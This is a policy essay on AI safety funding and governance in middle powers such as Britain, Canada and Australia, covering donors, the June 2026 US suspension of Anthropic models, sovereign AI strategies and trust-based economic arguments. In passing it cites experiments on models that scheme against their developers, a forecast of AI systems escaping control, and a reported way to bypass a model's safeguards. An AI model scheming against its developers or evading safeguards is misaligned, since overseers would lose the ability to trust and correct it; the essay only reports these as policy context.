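People in the field disagree about whether more of their money should go to research or to advocacy. In May 2025 a writer called Mass_Driver estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that advocacy should be the central activity because the main problem is companies' bad incentives. García Martínez, who quotes the estimate, cares less about the exact ratio but agrees that advocacy urgently needs more resources. She argues that politicians won't find the research by themselves, and that at some point spending another month on a detail achieves less than talking to someone who can act.

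The case for research is that advocates use it constantly. Her briefings cite experiments by Apollo Research on models that scheme against their developers. Advocates in every country can use a good experiment for years, whereas an adviser has to start again with many politicians after each election. Advocates whose claims go beyond the evidence may have to retract them in front of the people whose trust they need.

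The evidence from middle powers doesn't clearly support either side. Canadian ministers left out binding rules that their own advisers had proposed, so a lack of research or awareness doesn't explain the result. The Australian advocates' costed proposal for an institute was somewhere between research and advocacy. In a country with few specialists, a donor would probably do best to fund this kind of work by people who can read a technical paper and turn it into a legal clause or a budget line.

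Advocates often justify their requests by pointing to the industry's spending. García Martínez cites plans by technology companies and investors to spend up to 200 million dollars on the 2026 American elections. (Sums in the rest of this section are in US dollars unless marked otherwise.) That comparison needs updating because, by October, the largest pro-industry group had reported no new donations for a quarter, and political committees that favour AI safety had become "a major funding force", according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The imbalance in British ministers' diaries is better evidence for middle powers.

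### Who pays

In 2026, the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures launched a funding call dedicated to middle powers, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. It offers about 10 million dollars, mostly in grants of 100,000 to 2 million dollars. Applications closed on 23 October, and Astralis promised final decisions within eight weeks. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss non-profit that plans to give away up to 100 million dollars in total, according to the grants database Granted AI.

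The funders want middle powers to recognise what is at stake, build leverage, use it to make AI safer, and help the United States and China coordinate. They also want more people in the field, and invited "researchers, writers, builders and conveners", which could include people on both sides of the argument about research and advocacy. They reason from a forecast that developers will probably automate AI research within a decade, and that the resulting systems could put extreme power in a few hands or escape control. A government that finds this forecast implausible could still want some of the same projects, such as better testing.

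Six advisers helped with the call, including Yoshua Bengio and Anton Leicht, who disagree about whether middle powers should regulate frontier models. The countries the funders had in mind are nearly all rich: Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, as well as the EU. The funders were open to others, but applicants from countries such as Kenya or Chile first had to argue that their country mattered. A specialist who discusses AI policy with Nigerian officials has complained that the field's fellowships, think tanks and funding all developed without Nigerians. The specialist finds that those officials hear existential risk as somebody else's problem, but pay attention at once to economic dependence on San Francisco.

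Small sums can matter in this field. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a global pause in AI development, costs around 100,000 pounds a year to run. It helped organise a march of about 300 people in London in February 2026, but that spring it had no secure funding beyond the end of June.

Much larger donors dominate the field. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It closed its open call for AI governance projects in January 2026. It expected to increase its giving, but wanted its staff to spend more time finding gaps themselves (Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*). This may put money to better use, but it also makes funding harder to get for someone in Seoul or Nairobi whom the staff have never met.

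Future funding depends heavily on the companies that safety groups want to restrain. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected AI wealth to add about 40 billion dollars a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed on the stock market. Only part of that would go to AI safety. Anthropic has since listed. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expected the two listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

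Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that several major safety donors are heavily exposed. A group in Ottawa or Canberra could then lose its grant because share prices fell in New York. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares also have a conflict of interest, since they would lose money if a campaign for strict rules succeeded.

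### Do a few donors set the agenda?

Britain had this argument in 2023, when critics noticed that several people and organisations around the Frontier AI Taskforce had links to effective altruism. The movement tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers, and parts of it prioritise preventing human extinction. Three of the four partner organisations the taskforce announced that September had received money from donors associated with the movement.

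*Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (Byline Times, 2023), an investigation by the journalism non-profit The Citizens, traced many more connections. David Krueger, a taskforce researcher, had studied under Bengio, a taskforce adviser, and helped Bengio's institute get a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Paul Christiano, another member, had advised Open Philanthropy and worked at OpenAI. Matt Clifford's company had taken investment from two founders of DeepMind. The science department did not explain how its conflict-of-interest policy applied to the members.

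These links were real, and the department should have answered. But they show only who knew whom and who funded whom, and the investigation identified no decision that a donor had changed. A government spokesperson disputed that the movement influenced AI policy. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identified as an effective altruist, pointed out that think tanks had been petitioning the government about extreme risks for years. He doubted that they had become any better at it, and thought the world had got worse.

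Donors' influence was probably greatest before the taskforce existed. When ministers suddenly wanted people who understood extreme risks from AI, many of the candidates had built their careers on grants from a few donors, because hardly anybody else paid for such work. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs wait for an opportunity to promote their ideas, and donors had funded much of that wait. They did not need to tell ministers what to do. Fewer researchers on bias or workers' rights were ready to step into such roles.

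Critics have since attacked effective altruism from opposite directions. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but argues that effective altruism and related ideas get "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused the same movement of obstructing Silicon Valley. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. Sacks relied on work by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than a billion dollars to a handful of donors, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

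Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognised. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg two better arguments. He said the donors can hardly have manufactured public distrust, because most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. He also said that rich people's concern about a risk is no reason to dismiss it. When the Trump administration renewed the attack in September 2026, critics called it a distraction from growing public concern (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

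The concentration of money is a problem even if the donors are right about the risk. Groups with the same few funders may hesitate to criticise one another, and a minister who hears the same view from five of them may think they reached it independently. One researcher, Bengio, has chaired the international report, advised the British institute, helped plan the Singapore meeting, founded LawZero and advised the Astralis call. He is well qualified for each role, but because he has held so many, it is hard to find a prominent expert who can assess his views from outside.

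Companies can also recruit the people governments rely on. After Clifford joined Anthropic in 2026, openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) complained that British start-ups would now compete with the country's best-connected AI lobbyist. His new job gives a company a more direct interest in his contacts than did any of the investments The Citizens found in 2023.

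Advocates can easily reduce the suspicion by naming their main funders at the first meeting and in every submission. Officials who learn about the funding from a newspaper instead will wonder what else they haven't been told. Governments can help by paying for some independent expertise and by asking every outside adviser, including those from companies, to declare grants, shares and job offers.

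## Safety and sovereignty

Companies in two countries own nearly all frontier AI models, so a government can hire excellent AI experts and still have no frontier models for them to test. In June 2026 the United States cut the rest of the world off from two of these models overnight. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a workshop held five days later, describes national control over AI as a once niche concern that is now a widely shared priority. Safety advocates therefore often approach ministers who are already thinking about national control, which is a different problem from safety.

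### The June 2026 cut-off

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company thought it too dangerous for general release. Anthropic said that by early June they had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June the company announced that it would give access to about 150 more organisations, in industries such as power, healthcare and communications. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the number of countries at 15. Free Press Journal reported that these included India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

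Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and its more limited public version, Fable 5. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had examined the method and thought it exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards before the launch.

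On 26 June, the US Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again but kept its restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The administration also appeared to pressure OpenAI to limit its newest model for a time, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

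The practical damage abroad may have been small. The order named only the two newer models, not the Mythos Preview that Anthropic had promised its new partners, and the company said that access to its other models would not change. According to Stanford FSI, the main international reaction was concern that Washington had a "kill switch" for models used worldwide.

This is an awkward precedent for safety advocates. American officials stopped a model because they doubted its safeguards, which is roughly what many advocates want governments to be able to do. Anthropic agreed that governments should have this power, provided they use it through a fair and transparent process set out in law. But outside the United States, the episode strengthened the case for independence from America much more than the case for controlling dangerous models.

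Middle powers were already looking for more independence. The European Commission published a plan to rely less on American technology on 3 June, and Canada's strategy followed a day later, according to PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). Officials also had an older worry about the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data from companies headquartered in the United States even if the data is stored abroad. Chatham House reports that the Canadian government warned in a November 2025 paper that such foreign legal claims put the country's control of its data at risk.

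Matching American spending isn't realistic. Brookings cites estimates that private investors put about 286 billion dollars into American AI in 2025, and that five American companies will make capital investments of more than 700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI. (Sums are in US dollars except where marked, and in the discussion of Cohere.)

### Ways to depend less

Sovereign AI, in the strict sense, is AI capacity that a country can use and control without another state's permission. No middle power has it at every stage from chips to finished services, so each government has to choose where to depend on others. Chatham House sets out four approaches: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a great power, sharing resources with other countries and hedging between suppliers. South Korea is trying a more ambitious approach, which its lead strategist calls "full-stack" sovereignty.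 The table draws on Chatham House and Brookings.

| Approach | Example | What it costs | What the country still doesn't control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | The Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | Heavy investment in one or two niches that may lose their value | US export rules, which reach some equipment made abroad with American technology |
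| Align | The United Arab Emirates, which is hosting a huge data centre for OpenAI | A commitment to invest 200 billion dollars in AI infrastructure | Whether American priorities change |
| Share | The European Union | Up to 10 billion euros of public money for gigafactories alone | American cloud services, on which most members still depend |
| Hedge | Japan, which combines American chips and cloud services with Japanese-language models | Enough skilled staff to run several systems and switch between them | The supply of advanced chips |
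| Build at home | South Korea | 75 billion dollars, announced in June 2025 | How far the American and Chinese leaders pull ahead |

Large sums may buy less independence than governments hope. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories. It plans to run them on about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia, so the US government could still interrupt the project. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, according to its science ministry, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Brookings considers South Korea's output impressive for the money spent but does not think its models match the best.

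Brookings wants middle powers to pool work that needs scale, such as computing and large training runs, while each keeps control of its own applications. It recommends concentrating on industrial AI and estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. The most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. But public authorities in the EU already spend roughly 2 trillion euros a year on goods and services, and Brookings proposes that governments commit part of their procurement budgets to suppliers from participating countries.

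Safety advocates should pay attention to government purchasing budgets. A ministry that buys AI for hospitals, railways or power grids has to specify what it wants, and could require independent tests and incident reports in the contract. These terms would not bind developers that sell nothing to governments, but ministries could introduce them without a new law on frontier models.

### Four possible worlds

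Winter-Levy and colleagues think the right strategy depends on how fast the most capable models improve and on the "frontier premium", their term for the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four worlds, which they name Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

In Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly, and a few companies with enormous computing power pull far ahead and learn to stop rivals from copying their models. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has the means and motive to reserve the best systems for itself. The Carnegie researchers suggest that some middle powers seek a position in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

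Safety advocates could help a middle-power country become a safer place to send a dangerous model. Secure data centres, vetted staff and competent testers would weaken the American argument that foreign access is reckless. These measures would not guarantee access, since Britain had unusually good testers and still lost access to Fable and Mythos 5 in June.

If the gap is large but progress is slow, as in Tiered Access, governments have more time to negotiate who gets which model. Advocates could help write the conditions for each tier, such as rules on security, permitted uses and incident reporting. These conditions would give a country some protection against a sudden change in US policy if several governments had agreed to them, but almost none if American officials could rewrite them alone.

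In the Transform or Die scenario, progress is fast and the gap is small, so cheap models soon match each advance. No single supplier can coerce a country, but nobody can keep a dangerous capability from malicious actors for long. A government would need help with cyber defence, biological security and testing the open models its ministries want to use. These are familiar safety projects, and they would let the country run foreign models on its own machines with more confidence.

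Adopt for Advantage, with slow progress and a small gap, looks most like an ordinary technology market. The main threat to independence is getting stuck with one supplier. Advocates could offer test methods that help ministries compare products and replace a bad one, though a group that campaigns on extinction risk might interest few officials.

The Carnegie researchers acknowledge that the two variables affect each other and that the world could move between scenarios. In 2026 it had features of at least two. The June restrictions looked like the beginning of Chokepoint World, but Brookings points out that countries could also get near-frontier Chinese models very cheaply. A testing team would be useful in all four scenarios, so a cautious government has good reason to fund one first.

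The scenarios also show a disagreement that talk of "sovereignty" can obscure, over how far cheap models should trail the best ones. An official who wants independence should hope for a small gap, while a researcher who worries about misuse may prefer a large one because it gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads.

### Where safety and independence conflict

A middle power that builds its own models may add another competitor to a race that many safety advocates want to slow. Each new frontier developer is another company that has to join any agreement on limits, and its government gains a reason to resist one. Stanford FSI discusses a "third stack", in which a coalition of middle powers would develop an alternative to American and Chinese technology, and warns that Washington might treat it as a challenge to US security.

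The conflict between safety and sovereignty is limited for now, because most sovereign AI projects are well behind the frontier. Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026) describes Cohere, Canada's leading developer, as focused on businesses and governments more than consumers. A model that summarizes a ministry's documents adds little to the risk of losing control of AI. The conflict would become serious if middle powers pooled their money to build frontier models, as some analysts recommend.

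Open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, create a sharper conflict. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models significantly better than relying on foreign proprietary ones, and Brookings recommends keeping open models as a fallback. The June episode illustrates their advantage, since Anthropic could withdraw Fable from every user in the world within hours, and no developer could do that with a model that thousands of people had already copied.

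Safety researchers worry that a developer can't recall an open model if someone discovers that it can help make a biological weapon. But an advocate who opposes all open models is asking a country to depend on companies whose services a foreign government can cut off, and few ministers would accept that after June. Advocates might be more persuasive if they asked the government to test open models before adopting them and to refuse public money for releasing any that fail. A fallback for hospitals or tax offices also only has to keep the service running, so it doesn't have to be a frontier model.

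The third conflict is over bargaining power. A country with something the United States needs, such as chip-making equipment or cheap energy, can use it to ask for access to models or for safety rules on the companies that build them, but it may not get both. Stanford FSI warns that a country might be able to use such leverage only once before its customers find another supplier.

Proposals for how middle powers could use their leverage vary widely. Forethought, a research organisation, discusses a deal in which they keep supplying chips to the United States in return for continued access to frontier AI. It adds that allies might later demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal. This goes far beyond anything a trade ministry would propose today. Leicht, by contrast, sees a danger that countries with poor prospects in an AI-driven economy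 will try to slow progress down. Safety campaigners might welcome such efforts, but American officials would probably regard them as hostile whether the motive was economic or safety-related.

Joint projects between middle powers could conflict with membership of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 governments, which Brookings discusses. According to the draft, countries that join Pax Silica can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter's immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters couldn't establish whether it would be sent. But a coalition that set its own safety standards for American models might well count as duplicative too.

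Safety demands do not always use up bargaining power, though. Stanford FSI suggests that the United States could offer reliable access in return for safety and security commitments. A country would then gain access by accepting rules for itself, such as better protection for its data centres. Asking Washington to restrain American companies would still use up some of its bargaining power.

The memo gives reasons to doubt that such a bargain would hold. Many governments do not trust American assurances, and countries without something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, would have little to offer. *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) argues more broadly that if Europe bets its industrial strength on integration with American frontier companies, those companies will only capture more of its economy. This argument could also apply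 to a safety bargain, since a country that rebuilt its data centres to meet American conditions would have more to lose when a later administration changed those conditions.

### Projects that serve both

Safety and sovereignty overlap most clearly in testing capacity. Chatham House advises countries that align with a great power to keep enough technical staff to monitor and evaluate foreign systems, so that they have options if the relationship deteriorates. The same staff can check whether a model is dangerous. In June, a government without testers could not independently judge whether American officials were right to worry about Fable.

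Testers depend on access, which the United States can withhold. An institute can reduce this problem by also working on open models, which it can use without permission. Its staff could then keep their skills and test methods up to date if access were cut off, although they would miss new developments at the frontier.

Cyber defence appeals to officials who have little interest in loss of control. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises showed that middle powers are stronger together. Shared warnings and jointly tested defences protect a country whether the attacker uses an American, a Chinese or a home-made model. They also involve less confrontation with Washington than demanding new rules would. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes growing interest in cooperation among middle powers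 and argues that Britain should lead it. Cyber defence would be an easy place for that cooperation to begin.

Secure computing can serve both safety and sovereignty, but only if "secure" means more than domestically owned. A well-protected data centre at home makes it harder for spies to steal a model. It is also subject to national law, so a minister could order its owner to disconnect a dangerous system, as Alex Sobel's British amendment proposed. Domestic ownership guarantees neither benefit, and a domestic company with weak security could leak a model as easily as a foreign one.

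The ability to switch suppliers may be the most neglected overlap between safety and sovereignty. Chatham House recommends that countries that hedge should require AI products to work with one another and set aside money to replace a supplier that cuts them off. The same preparation would help a government stop using a model that its own testers found unsafe. A health service that can't function without one company's model, for example, will struggle to stop using it.

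### Canada buys into Cohere

Canada is the best recent test of whether safety gets a place in a sovereignty programme. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised money to Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The same day, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, warned a Montréal conference that without innovation at home the country would have to "rent" AI from its neighbours (Reynolds, 2026, *Build out artificial intelligence here or ‘rent’ from neighbours, AI minister says*).

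Six weeks later, Mark Carney announced that the government would invest up to 1.6 billion dollars in Cohere in return for shares. The maximum is 32 times what the June strategy gave the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Nvidia, the dominant American chip designer, also owns part of Cohere, Canada's sovereign AI company.

In *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada lists five commitments by the company. By 2030, Cohere will create at least 1,000 technical jobs and spend at least 1.7 billion dollars on computing in Canada. It will also keep its headquarters in the country and invest in research partnerships. The last commitment is to "keep working" with the safety institute to promote the safe development and use of advanced AI.

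The safety commitment has no number or date, and doesn't specify which models the institute will see or when. The word "keep" suggests that it mostly continues an existing arrangement. Nothing the government has published shows who asked for it. An official may have insisted on it, or Cohere may have offered it as something that demanded little of the company, whose chief AI officer had held part of the task force's safety brief.

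The government missed a fairly easy opportunity to attach safety conditions to Cohere's funding. It will pay the money in stages and expects regular reports on Cohere's progress, so it could have made a later payment depend on Cohere giving the institute each new model before release and reporting serious incidents within a fixed time. These conditions would have bound only one company, whose models are not the ones that most worry safety researchers. But the institute would have gained a contractual right to examine a developer's models, which it did not get under the June strategy.

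The rest of the programme followed in November's federal budget, which proposed support for 500 megawatts of Canadian computing capacity and money for digital regulation and AI governance, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). Nichols (2026) reported in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* that the government wanted to make room for smaller start-ups, which larger companies were crowding out of the competition for computing power.

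On 26 November, Solomon announced new rules for a 1-billion-dollar fund that helps Canadian companies pay for computing. The fund will cover up to 80 per cent of the bill from a Canadian-owned provider but only 50 per cent from the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign one. In the fund's first phase, both qualified for 67 per cent. To get the higher rate, a customer must choose a provider that is Canadian in its registration, ownership, operation and decision-making, and that processes and stores data in Canada.

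In *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, McIntyre (2026) calls these rules the government's clearest definition of sovereignty so far. None of the criteria she lists concerns how well the provider protects a model from theft or whether it could shut down a dangerous one. An advocate could ask for both without challenging the fund's aim, since a foreign spy who copies a model also undermines Canadian control.

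Foreign companies can still outspend the Canadian government on computing in Canada. Meta has committed 13 billion dollars to a single data centre in Alberta, while Ottawa had committed about 2 billion to computing, according to Tony Oweke's *Canada's AI Playbook*, from the Council on Foreign Relations. The playbook describes the main trade-off as between control and cost, because computing that Canada owns will probably be smaller and more expensive than what it could rent. It also relays a complaint that the June strategy puts nobody in charge of coordinating national security across its six parts.

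### Does sovereignty strengthen safety?

Those who think sovereignty helps safety can argue that ministers will hesitate to impose testing rules or order a model off the market if they fear that an American company or president will cut off the AI their hospitals and banks use. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the same fear makes middle powers reluctant to press for strict rules. A country with alternatives can regulate more firmly. Independent countries also make it harder for one government to control the most powerful AI alone, and many safety researchers consider that concentration of power dangerous in itself.

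The opposing view is that sovereignty diverts money, staff and political attention from safety. Stanford FSI found that debates about sovereignty rarely focus on catastrophic threats, which many governments regard as remote. Canada's programme fits this description. Part-ownership of Cohere could also make the government a weaker regulator of the company. Carney said it was "in all our interests for Cohere to succeed". A minister who later wanted to delay one of its models would have to explain the cost to taxpayers, who now own part of the company.

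Events in 2026 support the second view more than the first. Australia has no frontier developer and relies on American models, yet its government promised binding duties for the companies that build them. Canada has spent far more on independence and has proposed no such duties. Two countries can't settle the question, and Australia had a breach of its own to respond to, but these cases suggest that a government can regulate without first becoming independent.

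The first view could still prove right about enforcement. Australia's rules won't really be tested until a company refuses to comply and the government has to decide whether it can do without that company's models. The government will be in a much better position if it has a tested replacement ready, even one that is a year behind.

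## Safety, economic growth and other policy goals

A government can want independence from American AI companies and still want its hospitals, farms and small businesses to use much more AI. Wider use of this kind was the main aim of Canada's 2026 strategy and Britain's January 2025 plan. Few safety advocates oppose it, but their proposals compete with it for public money, officials' time and parliamentary time, and so far governments have mostly given those proposals lower priority.

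### Why deployment comes first

The ministry responsible for a national AI strategy is usually also responsible for economic growth. In Australia, the same ministry is also responsible for the safety institute. Files released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that its officials planned to set up the institute within the department, in advice cleared the day before the announcement. Under "consultation", they listed two of the department's own divisions and the National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI. Officials have redacted much of the file, so other agencies may also have been consulted.

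The benefits of deployment are also easier to count than the benefits of safety testing. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy* reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, which would be worth up to £47 billion a year to Britain on average over a decade. A finance minister can cite that figure in a budget speech, but nobody can produce a comparable figure for a disaster that testing prevented.

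Companies also meet ministers far more often than other groups do. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between industry and British ministers from October 2024 to December 2025. The science and technology department (DSIT) held 314 of them, or nearly five a week. By their count, ministers there heard 8.7 industry voices for every voice from outside industry.

Both authors were ControlAI collaborators, so they had an interest in showing that the industry gets more attention. But they used ministers' published meeting records and the official register of lobbyists, which anyone can check. Their totals don't quite match their ratio of 8.7. They found only 28 non-industry voices at DSIT, and 314 divided by 28 is about 11, so the ratio probably comes from a different way of counting, such as by organisation instead of by meeting.

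The count omits informal contacts, companies' in-house lobbying and meetings with special advisers, political appointees who are often the last to brief ministers. For special advisers, DSIT publishes only meetings with senior media figures. The count also omits civil servants' meetings. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025) reported that DSIT officials met Google at least eight times in the last quarter of 2024, more than any other company.

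Journalists with no apparent link to ControlAI found a similar pattern. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 meetings between ministers and five large technology companies in the second half of 2024. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close* put the total at 161 when senior officials and other industry lobbyists were included. Kyle, then the technology secretary, replied that meeting companies is "how you deliver value for the public". He had a point, since a minister in that role needs to speak to AI companies to do the job well.

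A meeting is weak evidence of influence for a company, just as it is for a campaign group. DSIT's records show that Kyle discussed the objectives of Britain's AI plan with Anthropic, AMD, Microsoft and Google on 6 and 7 January 2025 (DSIT, 2025). The government published the plan on 13 January, so the text was probably almost final when they met, and he may have been seeking the companies' support for the launch rather than their advice. But no safety group is known to have had a similar round of talks that week.

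### Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan

Within days of winning the July 2024 election, the Labour government commissioned the technology investor Matt Clifford to write the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. In a foreword, Kyle argued that Britain should lead the world in seizing AI's opportunities, as it had on safety. The plan contains 50 recommendations on matters such as computing power, public data, skills and the use of AI in public services.

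The UK government agreed to take forward all 50 recommendations in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, according to Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025). It had slight reservations about two, one on building a training set of British media and the other on immigration. The government noted that the plan dealt less with safety than with productivity and growth. In the government's response to the plan, Prime Minister Keir Starmer wrote that the AI race was speeding up and that Britain "must continue to move fast".

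Clifford wanted the government to press ahead with AI-specific rules for frontier models, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. He also wanted sector regulators to promote innovation. Pinsent Masons' *UK AI action plan provides for shift in regulatory approach* explains that if they did not do enough, he wanted Britain to consider a more centralised system. Safety advocates often ask for a central AI regulator too, but they want it to have the power to stop dangerous models, whereas Clifford wanted centralisation to promote innovation.

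The government committed to a series of actions, most of them due within a year. Nearly two years later it had not introduced the frontier AI rules that Labour had also promised in its manifesto. Ministers could approve data centre zones or buy computing power largely on their own authority, but a frontier AI bill needed time in Parliament. It would also have annoyed the US government, and no department's growth target depended on it. The published record doesn't show that the Action Plan displaced the bill, but the plan did give the responsible department dozens of other things to do first, each with a deadline and companies waiting for it.

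### The claim that safety speeds up adoption

Australian advocates tried to use the government's interest in growth to argue for an AI safety institute. In its January 2025 budget submission, Good Ancestors valued AI at A$45 billion to A$600 billion a year to Australia by 2030 and argued that public distrust was slowing adoption. It said a safety institute would raise trust, so people would adopt AI sooner and the economy would grow. It put the institute's cost at no more than about 0.1 per cent of the benefits.

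The two ends of that range appear to come from different studies. The A$45 billion matches the lowest estimate in *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023), which the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, wrote with Microsoft and which covers only generative AI. The A$600 billion is probably from the consultancy McKinsey. According to InnovationAus, the Australian government had cited a McKinsey estimate of A$170 billion to A$600 billion for AI and automation together. McKinsey's *Generative AI and the future of work in Australia* later acknowledged that a lot had changed in the five years since its earlier automation report.

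The Tech Council's method shows what the trust argument leaves out. The council estimated that generative AI could automate or assist with 44 per cent of the hours people work, then used the history of internet adoption in Australia to project what share of those hours would involve AI by 2030. Its slow, medium and fast scenarios were 13, 21 and 33 per cent, worth A$45 billion, A$75 billion and A$115 billion a year. Each percentage point of adoption is therefore worth about A$3.5 billion a year.

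The fast scenario is worth about 2.6 times as much as the slow one, mainly because the analysts assumed about 2.5 times as much adoption. They mentioned trust as one of several challenges, but it was not a stated input to the scenarios. Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper* nevertheless presents the ratio as a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust". This attributes the whole difference between fast and slow adoption to trust, and ignores skills, cost and whether the products are useful.

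A sound estimate would need three numbers. The first two are how much an institute raises trust and how much adoption follows from a given rise in trust. Multiplying these by the value of a point of adoption, and subtracting the cost, gives the net gain:

*gain = rise in trust × extra adoption per unit of trust × A$3.5 billion − cost*

The Tech Council's work supplies only the estimate that each percentage point of adoption is worth A$3.5 billion a year. At that rate, an institute costing A$50 million a year would break even if it raised adoption by 0.014 percentage points. No survey could detect such a small change, and a training scheme or an advertising campaign could pass the same test, so the argument is less convincing than it sounds. The same arithmetic can also be used against regulation, since a safety law that reduced adoption by one percentage point would cost A$3.5 billion a year.

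People with different aims have cited the A$115 billion figure. According to the University of Sydney's *Big tech says AI could boost economy* (2025), OpenAI hired the Tech Council's former chief executive and then cited the figure in an economic blueprint for Australia that included policy proposals. In April 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney cited it in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* to argue for raising the institute's budget to A$100 million a year. She added that regulators without technical advice might be too cautious and "inadvertently crush a huge industry". The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* argues that such forecasts ignore the costs of misuse, and that much of the profit would probably go to foreign companies.

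### Trust in surveys and use in practice

Many Australians have already adopted AI without trusting it, although Greg Sadler, the chief executive of Good Ancestors, claimed that "Australians won't adopt AI without trust" in a press release that Journal of Cyber Policy reprinted as *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked people in 47 countries about their trust in AI and their use of it. The table combines their Australian results with the averages in their *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*.

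| Group | Willing to trust AI | Use AI regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 36% | About 50% |
| Advanced economies | 39% | 58% |
| Emerging economies | 57% | 80% |
| All 47 countries | 46% | 66% |

In every group, more people use AI than are willing to trust it. Trust and use rise together, which gives the advocates some support. But familiarity with AI could lead to trust, rather than trust leading to use, or both could follow from finding AI useful. People in emerging economies were also more likely to think existing safeguards were adequate, so strict new rules probably don't explain their greater trust.

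Workplace behaviour is a further reason for caution, because 57 per cent of Australian employees who used AI admitted relying on its output without checking its accuracy. Eighty-three per cent of Australians told the researchers that assurances, such as monitoring or compliance with international standards, would make them more willing to trust AI. They were predicting their own feelings, however, and nobody has checked whether they would then use AI more.

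The best evidence for the trust argument comes from Australian small businesses. *AI adoption insights* (Leaver, 2026) reports that about 65 per cent of those that had not adopted AI said they distrusted its decisions or wanted to keep human control, the most common reason given. But 54 per cent thought AI was irrelevant to their business, and more tests of frontier models wouldn't give a builder or farmer a use for it. Some who prefer human control might also still want it however safe AI became.

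British evidence is less favourable. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) interviewed 3,500 businesses about what had stopped them from adopting AI. Seventy-one per cent had found no use for it and 60 per cent lacked skills, while 28 per cent mentioned unclear regulation and 22 per cent ethical concerns. Of those that mentioned ethical concerns, 80 per cent called them a significant barrier. In follow-up interviews, though, most businesses said worries about trust had neither prevented nor delayed their use of AI.

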